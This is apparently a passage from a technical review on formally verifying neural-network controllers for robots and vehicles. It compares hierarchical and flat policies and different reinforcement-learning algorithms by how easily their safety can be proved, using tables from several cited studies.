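Three of the same researchers had taken the opposite approach a year earlier. *Cocktail* (2021) describes how to blend several controllers, using weights learned by reinforcement learning, and then train a single network to imitate the blend. The training also keeps the network's Lipschitz constant small to make it easier to verify. Merging suits tasks where all the controllers aim for roughly the same path, because the verifier then has one smooth function to bound. Keeping them separate is better when one controller passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, since their average may steer into it.

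### What happens at the switching boundary

A planner divides the state space into regions, each with its own low-level controller. The set of states that the verifier computes often extends across a boundary between two regions, and even when it doesn't, the verifier can locate the boundary only approximately. Near a boundary, the verifier therefore has to follow every controller it can't rule out, and the proof requires each of them to be safe, even if the planner always chooses correctly.

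In the first left-turn proof, the bounds on the planner were so loose that they did not rule out stopping, yielding or proceeding. The proof succeeded because each of the three networks kept the car safe from every state in the starting set, so it would also have held for a planner that chose at random. The planner's training matters for efficiency, but it contributed nothing to safety here.

The hierarchy still helps here because none of the three low-level networks has to divide its trajectories. The yielding network always yields, so it can respond smoothly to small differences in position, and the set of states it can reach stays connected. The verifier handles three ordinary problems instead of one in which trajectories from a narrow interval of starting positions must pass on both sides of an obstacle.

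The designer has to make the low-level controllers overlap, so that at every point on the boundary between two regions both controllers are safe, with a margin at least as wide as the verifier's error. A junction where the car can safely go first until the last moment it can safely brake leaves no such margin. The planner may then pass every test and still be impossible to verify.

Verification also becomes harder as the planner makes more decisions. If the planner chooses one of three behaviours at t = 6 and keeps to it, the verifier follows at most three cases. If it chooses again every half second until t = 14, there are 3^16, or about 43 million, possible sequences. Merging them would again enlarge the computed set. Liu and colleagues saw some of this effect in the version with a changing prediction, where the planner made several decisions and the reachable set was much larger. They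 note that more frequent decisions let the car adapt sooner but take more effort to verify.

A flat policy with discrete actions raises this problem at every step, because the verifier must consider each action the policy might choose. With a planner that rarely switches, the problem arises less often. This advantage comes from the hierarchy's structure, but it disappears if the planner chooses again at every step, as the racing car's planner can when it misclassifies a segment.

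### Dividing the proof instead of the policy

A large proof can also be split into smaller ones without a hierarchy. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) keep the flat policy unchanged and divide the proof of an invariant, a set of states that the system can't leave. The verifier must show that every state in the set leads to a state that is also in the set, which involves both the network and the system's equations of motion. General logic solvers can express the whole problem but are slow on large networks, while specialised network verifiers often can't handle the equations.

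Zhou and Tripakis therefore place an intermediate statement, called a bridge predicate, between the two halves:

- If the state is in the set and the network chooses the action, the bridge predicate holds.
- If the bridge predicate holds and the system moves according to its equations, the next state is in the set.

If both statements are true, the set is an invariant. A bridge predicate that describes only the actions may not be enough. For the toy car that steers back to the centre with L = 2, "the sideways speed is between −10 and 10 cm per second" is true for every offset within 5 cm. But it also allows a car 5 cm to the right to steer further right, so the proof fails. The bridge predicate has to link states to actions, for example "if the offset is between 4 and 5 cm, the sideways speed is between −10 and −8 cm per second".

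An algorithm finds these links automatically:

1. Start with the whole proposed invariant as one box.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the actions that the network can choose from that box.
3. Use a logic solver to check whether every state in the box, combined with every action within the bounds, leads to a state inside the invariant.
4. If so, the box is finished. If every combination leads outside, the proposed invariant is false.
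5. Otherwise, halve the box along every dimension and repeat the process for each piece.

The test task is a small maze in which a network trained by reinforcement learning moves an object in two dimensions and must keep it inside a rectangle. In the version with noise, each movement is multiplied by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. The table compares the divided proof with Z3, a general logic solver, applied to the whole problem at once.

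| Neurons in each of two layers | Z3 alone | Divided proof | Z3 alone, with noise | Divided proof, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 3,002 s | 0.4 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | over 1 hour | 0.5 s |
| 128 | over 1 hour | 2.2 s | over 1 hour | 1.4 s |
| 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | over 1 hour | 5.2 s |

All of these results are proofs except the one for 128 neurons without noise, where the algorithm showed that the proposed set is not an invariant. For 56 neurons, dividing the proof made it almost 3,000 times faster without changing the policy or its training.

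The comparison favors the method because Z3 isn't designed for large networks. In the version without noise, NNV took only a few seconds to compute reachable sets for 50 steps with the largest network. However, it failed on some of the other problems and, unlike an invariant, covers only a fixed number of steps. Zhou and Tripakis also supply the proposed invariant themselves, which avoids the difficult search for one. Their proof covers only safety, not whether the object reaches its goal. With two state variables, each split produces four pieces, but with twelve it would produce 4,096.

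Other researchers have improved proofs for flat controllers by analysing several steps together. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) studies controllers that receive camera images. A second network generates an image for each state, so the guarantee covers generated images rather than real ones. An earlier method bounded the controller's output separately and simplified the reachable set after every step. Cai and colleagues combine the image generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network and unroll several steps before simplifying, which preserves the link between states and actions for longer. For a taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175 percent larger than theirs. For an emergency braking system, the earlier method couldn't prove any state safe, while theirs could analyse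 the system.

A hierarchical proof that moves from one box to the next also loses information at each boundary, so dividing a task doesn't always help. Given these results, such a proof needs to be compared with the best available proof for a flat controller. Otherwise, researchers may credit the policy's structure with a gain that a different proof method could have achieved without the hierarchy.

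### What a fair comparison requires

To isolate the effect of hierarchy, an experiment would have to compare a hierarchical and a flat controller under the same conditions:

- Both have the same task, sensors, model of the system, safety property and starting states.
- The verifier, its settings, the hardware and the time limit are the same.
- Both get the same amount of training and the same number of attempts, and a verifier takes part in training either for both or for neither.
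- The networks have the same total size, or the experiment tests several sizes of each.
- Both controllers complete the task and survive dense testing.
- The flat controller's proof may use the same entry and exit regions as the hierarchy's.
- If trajectories have to divide, the flat controller has a hard switch too.

The experiment should also include several training runs, because two networks trained in the same way can differ in how much a verifier can prove about them. The time reported for the hierarchical proof should include the time needed to find the regions.

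The table applies these conditions to the main comparisons between single and hierarchical controllers.

| Task | Single controller | Hierarchy | Differences other than structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | No network finished a lap | Proved safe on any track | No working single network to verify |
| Left turn | Unsafe | Proved safe | Starting sets, number of networks, possibly the verifier |
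| Highway merge | Analysis stopped early | Proved safe | Number of networks, possibly the verifier |
| Docking from up to 5 m | 0 of 5 attempts certified | 5 of 5 certified | Number of networks, regions chosen by people, best of five kept at the first stage |
| Nine rooms | Nothing certified | 33 percent success certified | Single policy sometimes hit a wall, regions chosen by people |

In the racing-car study, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, five times for each size, and all of them failed. This shows that the divided task is easier to learn, but not that the hierarchy is easier to prove safe. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked.

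For the left turn, the hierarchy's starting sets are three times as wide as the single network's, which makes its task harder in that respect, but the sets are in different places. The merge uses the same starting set for both. In both tasks, the hierarchy has more networks, each as large as the single one. Liu and colleagues name two verification tools, and their wording suggests that they used ReachNN for the single network and POLAR for the hierarchy. If so, part of the difference could come from the tools. Liu and colleagues give no verification times.

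The docking experiment of Mandal and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because it uses the same training method and verifier for both designs. But each attempt combines training and verification, so when a single controller has no certificate after 12 hours, the cause could be an unsafe controller, a badly trained certificate or a slow proof. The experiment shows that a hierarchy makes it easier to produce a verified controller, which is what an engineer usually needs, but not that a finished hierarchy is easier to verify than an equally good single network. Wu and colleagues added controllers to cover their whole starting region, but those controllers also received extra training, which leaves a similar doubt.

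None of these five comparisons meets all the conditions. The hardest condition to meet is having a flat controller that performs as well as the hierarchy. One way to get such a controller would be to train a single network to imitate the finished hierarchy, as *Cocktail* does with its blend of controllers. The version of the racing car that receives its exact position would be a practical test case, because its hierarchical proof took only about four hours and its entry and exit regions are already known. If the single network received the segment type as an extra input, a verifier could check both controllers against the same contracts, with the same pieces of the starting set and the same time limit.

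## Does the choice of learning algorithm change what can be verified?

The other half of the dispute is about training. Researchers can keep the property, the verifier and the network's structure the same and vary only the learning algorithm. This section covers ordinary algorithms, which train for reward without a verifier.

Two learning algorithms can differ in how safe their controllers are or in how easy those controllers are to verify. Suppose a verifier checks 100 controllers from each algorithm. If it determines whether every controller is safe and finds 90 unsafe ones from the first algorithm and 10 from the second, the second algorithm produced safer controllers, but the verifier succeeded equally often with both. If it instead gets an answer for all 100 controllers from one algorithm and only 50 from the other in the same time, the second set is harder to verify, and its 50 unresolved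 controllers may be safe or unsafe.

### Three algorithms for one robot

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi et al., 2022) compares three algorithms on a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. DDQN learns a value for each action and picks the highest. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly. PPO trains a policy alongside a separate value estimate and limits how much each update can change the policy.

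Every policy was a network with two layers of 16 neurons, and its inputs were seven laser distances plus the angle and distance to the target. At each step the robot moved forward 5 cm or turned 30 degrees left or right. Amir and colleagues ran each algorithm with 52 random seeds and kept five policies per seed, saved after different amounts of training. This gave 260 policies per algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96 percent during training.

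The verifier, Marabou, then answered six queries about each policy, or 4,680 in total. Three test whether the robot can ever drive forward into an obstacle when it could have turned away. The other three test whether it can get stuck turning on the spot, either by alternating between left and right or by spinning in full circles in one direction.

A full circle takes 12 turns, so the query has to cover 12 consecutive decisions. Amir and colleagues simplified the query by making each turn equal to the angle between neighbouring laser rays. After a turn, six of the seven readings shift by one place, and only one is new.

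The table gives the number of policies that can fail, the number that provably can't, and the number of unsolved queries, which is calculated from the other two.

| Possible failure | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 / 12 / 0 | 254 / 6 / 0 | 197 / 63 / 0 |
| Collision, obstacle slightly left | 259 / 1 / 0 | 255 / 5 / 0 | 196 / 64 / 0 |
| Collision, obstacle slightly right | 258 / 2 / 0 | 252 / 8 / 0 | 207 / 53 / 0 |
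| Alternating left and right | 260 / 0 / 0 | 145 / 115 / 0 | 214 / 45 / 1 |
| Circling left | 56 / 77 / 127 | 5 / 185 / 70 | 26 / 198 / 36 |
| Circling right | 56 / 61 / 143 | 120 / 97 / 43 | 30 / 198 / 32 |

At least one kind of collision is possible for all 260 DDQN policies, 256 of the Reinforce policies and 236 of the PPO policies. PPO is therefore the safest of the three here, but it does worse than Reinforce on the alternating loop, with 214 violations against 145. Only two of the 780 policies passed all six checks, and both were trained with PPO. One of them requires twice as much distance from an obstacle as the other before it moves forward, so a policy can pass the checks and still be overcautious.

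A violation means that at least one sensor reading triggers the failure, however rarely the robot meets that reading, so a policy can succeed in 96 percent of runs and still fail the check. Such readings are also easy to miss. A gradient-based search, which repeatedly adjusts an input to make the network behave worse, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found.

### What the timeouts show

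Marabou answered all 2,340 collision queries, usually within seconds, so the collision results don't show which algorithm's policies are easier to verify. The algorithms differ only in the answers to those queries, which means they differ in safety.

The circling queries do show a difference in verifiability between algorithms. They usually ran for a few hours. Out of 520 circling queries per algorithm, Marabou left 270 unsolved for DDQN (52%), 113 for Reinforce (22%) and 68 for PPO (13%), nearly all because they reached the 12-hour limit. Amir and colleagues report solving times by query type, not by algorithm, so the number of unsolved queries is the best measure in their results of how hard each algorithm's policies are to verify.

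These gaps also make the safety comparison less certain. Amir and colleagues report that 44.8 percent of the solved circling queries for DDQN were violations, compared with 30.7 percent for Reinforce and 12.4 percent for PPO. Any number of the unsolved queries could also be violations, so the true share is between 22 and 73 percent for DDQN, between 24 and 46 percent for Reinforce, and between 11 and 24 percent for PPO. PPO has fewer violations than Reinforce even in the worst case, with at most 124 compared with at least 125. DDQN could have the most violations of the three or slightly fewer than PPO.

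It isn't clear why DDQN's policies are harder to verify. They may have more unstable neurons, but Amir and colleagues did not measure this. Amir and colleagues also used only one implementation and one group of settings for each algorithm, so a better-tuned DDQN might do better. The 260 policies are not independent, because each group of five comes from a single training run.

Within those groups of five, Amir and colleagues counted how often a policy provably avoided circling and a later policy from the same run did not. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO, although success rates stayed high. There may be further cases among the unsolved queries, especially for DDQN. A proof for one saved policy therefore gives little assurance about the next one, even when the algorithm and seed are the same.

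Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) seem to take the opposite view in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that inputs that fool a policy do not depend directly on the algorithm and are more likely an inherent property of neural networks. In one test, they trained 25 policies with PPO to move around a grid with obstacles. None collided in about 120,000 test actions each, but the verifier still found unsafe inputs for every seed, covering 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the input space on average.

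The two positions are compatible if they are about different questions. Nearly every policy in the robot study has some input that leads to a collision, whichever algorithm was used to train it. The algorithms differ in how many properties their policies violate and in the share of policies that violate none.

### Twelve networks for one corner

A study of the racing car follows the car through a turn, whereas the robot queries start from arbitrary sensor readings and don't follow the robot through a room. Before building their hierarchy, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained single networks to drive through one 90-degree right turn. The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the track and drives for seven seconds. The property to verify is that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall.

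The team trained controllers with two related algorithms, DDPG and TD3. In DDPG, one network chooses the actions and a second, the critic, estimates their value. TD3 adds another critic to make training more stable. Both algorithms used the same reward, which included a small penalty for sharp steering on the straights because smooth controllers are easier to verify. In the setup with 21 laser rays, the team trained three controllers for each combination of algorithm and network size.

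The verifier, Verisig, first cut the starting strip into 5 mm pieces. If a proof failed, the team tried 2 mm pieces and then 1 mm pieces, and gave up after ten hours at the smallest size. A controller that needed narrower pieces was harder to verify. The table also shows how each controller did in ten runs on a real car, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed. The total times are calculated from the averages and leave out failed attempts.

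| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Pieces needed | Total proof time (hours) | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 2 mm | 115 | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG | 64 | 5 mm | 63 | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG | 64 | no proof | – | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 mm | 466 | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 mm | 453 | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG | 128 | no proof | – | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | 5 mm | 53 | 8 | 9 |
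| TD3 | 64 | 5 mm | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 5 mm | 96 | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 5 mm | 255 | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 5 mm | 235 | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 | 128 | 5 mm | 151 | 9 | 9 |

Verisig proved all six TD3 controllers safe but only four of the six DDPG controllers. The other two may still be safe, but Verisig did not prove it. In the robot study, by contrast, the verifier resolved the collision queries for every policy.

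### Algorithm, size and seed

The difference in the number of proofs is weak evidence that the algorithm matters. If it made no difference, two failures among twelve controllers would both fall on the same algorithm about 45 percent of the time. The width of the pieces is better evidence. All six TD3 controllers needed only 5 mm pieces, compared with one of the six DDPG controllers, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

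The random seed also matters a lot. The three small DDPG networks differ only in their training run, yet one needed 5 mm pieces, another needed 2 mm pieces, and the third had no proof. A study that trained one network with each algorithm could have found DDPG as easy to verify as TD3, or impossible to verify, depending on the seed. Researchers would need about 30 controllers from each algorithm to reliably distinguish one that produces provable controllers 67 percent of the time from one that does so 95 percent of the time.

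Doubling the number of neurons per layer did not change how many controllers Verisig could prove safe, but it increased the average proof time for TD3 from about 80 hours to 214. A larger network can still be easier to verify than a smaller one if its output changes less sharply with its input. All the large TD3 networks, for instance, needed wider pieces than the first small DDPG network.

The number of laser rays limited verification more than the algorithm did. With 41 rays, the proof for the small TD3 network had to be split into 100 pieces, and the team stopped two of them after 24 hours, so even this proof is incomplete. The team had no proof for the large network with 41 rays or for either network with 61. From these results, the team estimated that Verisig can handle about 40 rays, a small fraction of what the real scanner provides.

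The verifier's version or settings also matter. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported proofs for only two DDPG controllers and five TD3 controllers, and the software crashed on the sixth TD3 controller. The real-car results for 11 of the 12 controllers are identical in both versions, so most of the networks were probably the same. TD3 had more proofs in both versions, but two DDPG networks gained proofs in the later one, probably without the networks having changed.

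### What the real car did

With the reflective surfaces covered, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. DDPG controllers completed 54 of 60 runs safely and TD3 controllers 55 of 60. The proved controllers did no better than the unproved ones: the ten proved controllers completed 90 of 100 runs safely, and the two unproved ones 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless describe the verification result as strongly correlated with safe performance in this setting. The crashes don't contradict the proofs, because they came from laser faults that the model leaves out.

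With the reflective surfaces exposed, TD3 controllers completed 50 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers only 22. A reflected ray registers as open space, and the proofs don't cover such readings. Among the DDPG controllers, a proof did not predict how well a controller handled these faults. The one that was easiest to verify completed two of its ten runs, while one without a proof completed eight.

TD3 may have done better, both in the proofs and with the surfaces exposed, because its controllers were less sensitive to changes in input. In simulations with five laser rays missing near the turn, two DDPG controllers were safe in 24 and 51 percent of runs, compared with 75 and 83 percent for two TD3 controllers. Even without faults, the DDPG controllers followed very different paths from slightly different starting positions. But the team did not compute Lipschitz constants for the networks, so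 this explanation remains untested.

### When verification can change the policy

In both studies, the networks stay fixed during verification. The choice of algorithm could matter less if the policy can change at that stage. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) describes such a test with four other standard algorithms: TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C. Each algorithm trained policies on four small control tasks for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps.

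A second procedure then trained a certificate for each policy, similar to the supermartingales of Žikelić and colleagues, while also updating the policy. It had 30 minutes to prove a success probability of 99.9999 percent. The researchers repeated each case with ten seeds and counted it as a failure if three or more runs timed out.

They conclude that the method is "generally agnostic" to the training algorithm, but the algorithm still affected how long the procedure took. On the easiest task, after a million training steps, it averaged 67 seconds for TRPO policies, 91 for A2C, 170 for SAC and 173 for TQC. Longer training also tended to make the proofs slightly slower, perhaps because the policies had become too specialised in earning reward.

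The settings used to train the certificate mattered at least as much. For balancing a pendulum, one group of settings failed in 5 of the 12 combinations of algorithm and training length, including at least one for each of the four algorithms, while another group succeeded in all 12. But on a harder version of the easiest task, the second group failed for the TQC and SAC policies with the longest training, and the first group succeeded. A researcher who tried only one group of settings could have blamed the algorithm for these failures.

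The test measures how good a starting point each algorithm provides, because the policy that is eventually verified is no longer the one the algorithm produced. This may be why the differences are smaller than in the robot study, although the tasks and verifiers also differ. If so, the choice of initial algorithm matters less to an engineer who plans to train with a verifier afterwards.

### Predictions for hierarchies

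All these experiments used flat controllers, so they don't directly show whether some ways of training a hierarchy produce controllers that are easier to verify. Comparisons are also difficult because multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which Marzari and colleagues call an open challenge. Still, we can make some predictions from the structure of the training methods.

A proof that works for a task of any length needs entry regions that the system keeps returning to. Suppose a low-level controller multiplies the car's offset from the centre line by c over one segment, and the verifier's errors add s. A region that extends r to each side can serve as both entry and exit region if

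c·r + s ≤ r, which means that r ≥ s/(1 − c).

If c is 1 or more, no such region exists. The table shows the smallest region for an error of 2 cm and the number of 5 mm pieces needed to cover it. The car's centre can be at most 60 cm from the centre line.

| c | Smallest half-width of the region | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 cm | 16 |
| 0.8 | 10 cm | 40 |
| 0.9 | 20 cm | 80 |
| 0.95 | 40 cm | 160 |
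| 0.97 | 67 cm, too wide for the track | – |
| 1 or more | none | – |

Joint training, where both levels learn together from the task reward, does not specifically make c small. With c = 1.1, a car that starts 5 cm off centre is only 13 cm off after ten segments and reaches the limit on the 27th. If it trains on tracks of ten segments, it never loses reward for this drift. Longer tracks may not help much, because if each segment takes 15 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, a crash 27 segments away counts for less than 2 percent of its full penalty. A verifier might still prove ten segments safe, but it could not find an entry region that works for every track.

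This prediction depends on the reward, however. If the task reward penalises distance from the centre line, joint training could also produce a small c. Joint training has one advantage, because each low-level controller trains on the states the planner actually delivers.

If the options collapse during joint training, the hierarchy should be no easier to verify than a flat controller, and it could be harder if every option lasts only one step.

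Training the low-level skills before the planner (bottom-up training) should produce mixed results. DIAYN rewards skills only for being distinguishable, so a skill can earn nearly the full reward by ending anywhere in the left half of a room if the other skills stay in the right half, even though half a room is a poor entry region for the next skill. DADS rewards predictable movement, so its skills should spread out less. Skill chaining should come closest to meeting the condition, because it trains each option to end where the next one usually succeeds.

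Specification-first training, where people define the regions in advance, should give the best results because it directly rewards reaching a chosen exit region. But the regions can again rule out faster policies. A car that has to return to within 4 cm of the centre line after every turn can't take the fastest path through two turns in a row.

An algorithm that reliably produces provable controllers saves far more work when a hierarchy's controllers are trained jointly than when their regions are fixed in advance. Suppose a hierarchy has five low-level controllers, and each has a two-thirds chance of being provable, as with DDPG on the racing car. If the chances are independent, all five are provable in only 13 percent of training runs. With fixed regions, engineers can retrain just the controllers that fail, so they would train 7.5 controllers on average to get five provable ones. Joint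 training changes all five on each attempt, so they would need about 7.6 full runs on average, or 38 controllers. If each controller had a 95 percent chance, the averages would fall to 5.3 controllers with fixed regions and 6.5 with joint training.

Researchers could test these predictions by training hierarchies for the same track in all three ways, using many seeds and the same algorithm for the low-level controllers. They could then apply the 2021 procedure for inferring regions from simulated runs to every hierarchy, including those trained without regions. If jointly trained hierarchies had usable entry regions as often as the others, the main prediction would be wrong. To distinguish safety from verifiability, researchers would also have to count proofs, violations and unsolved cases separately for each way of training.
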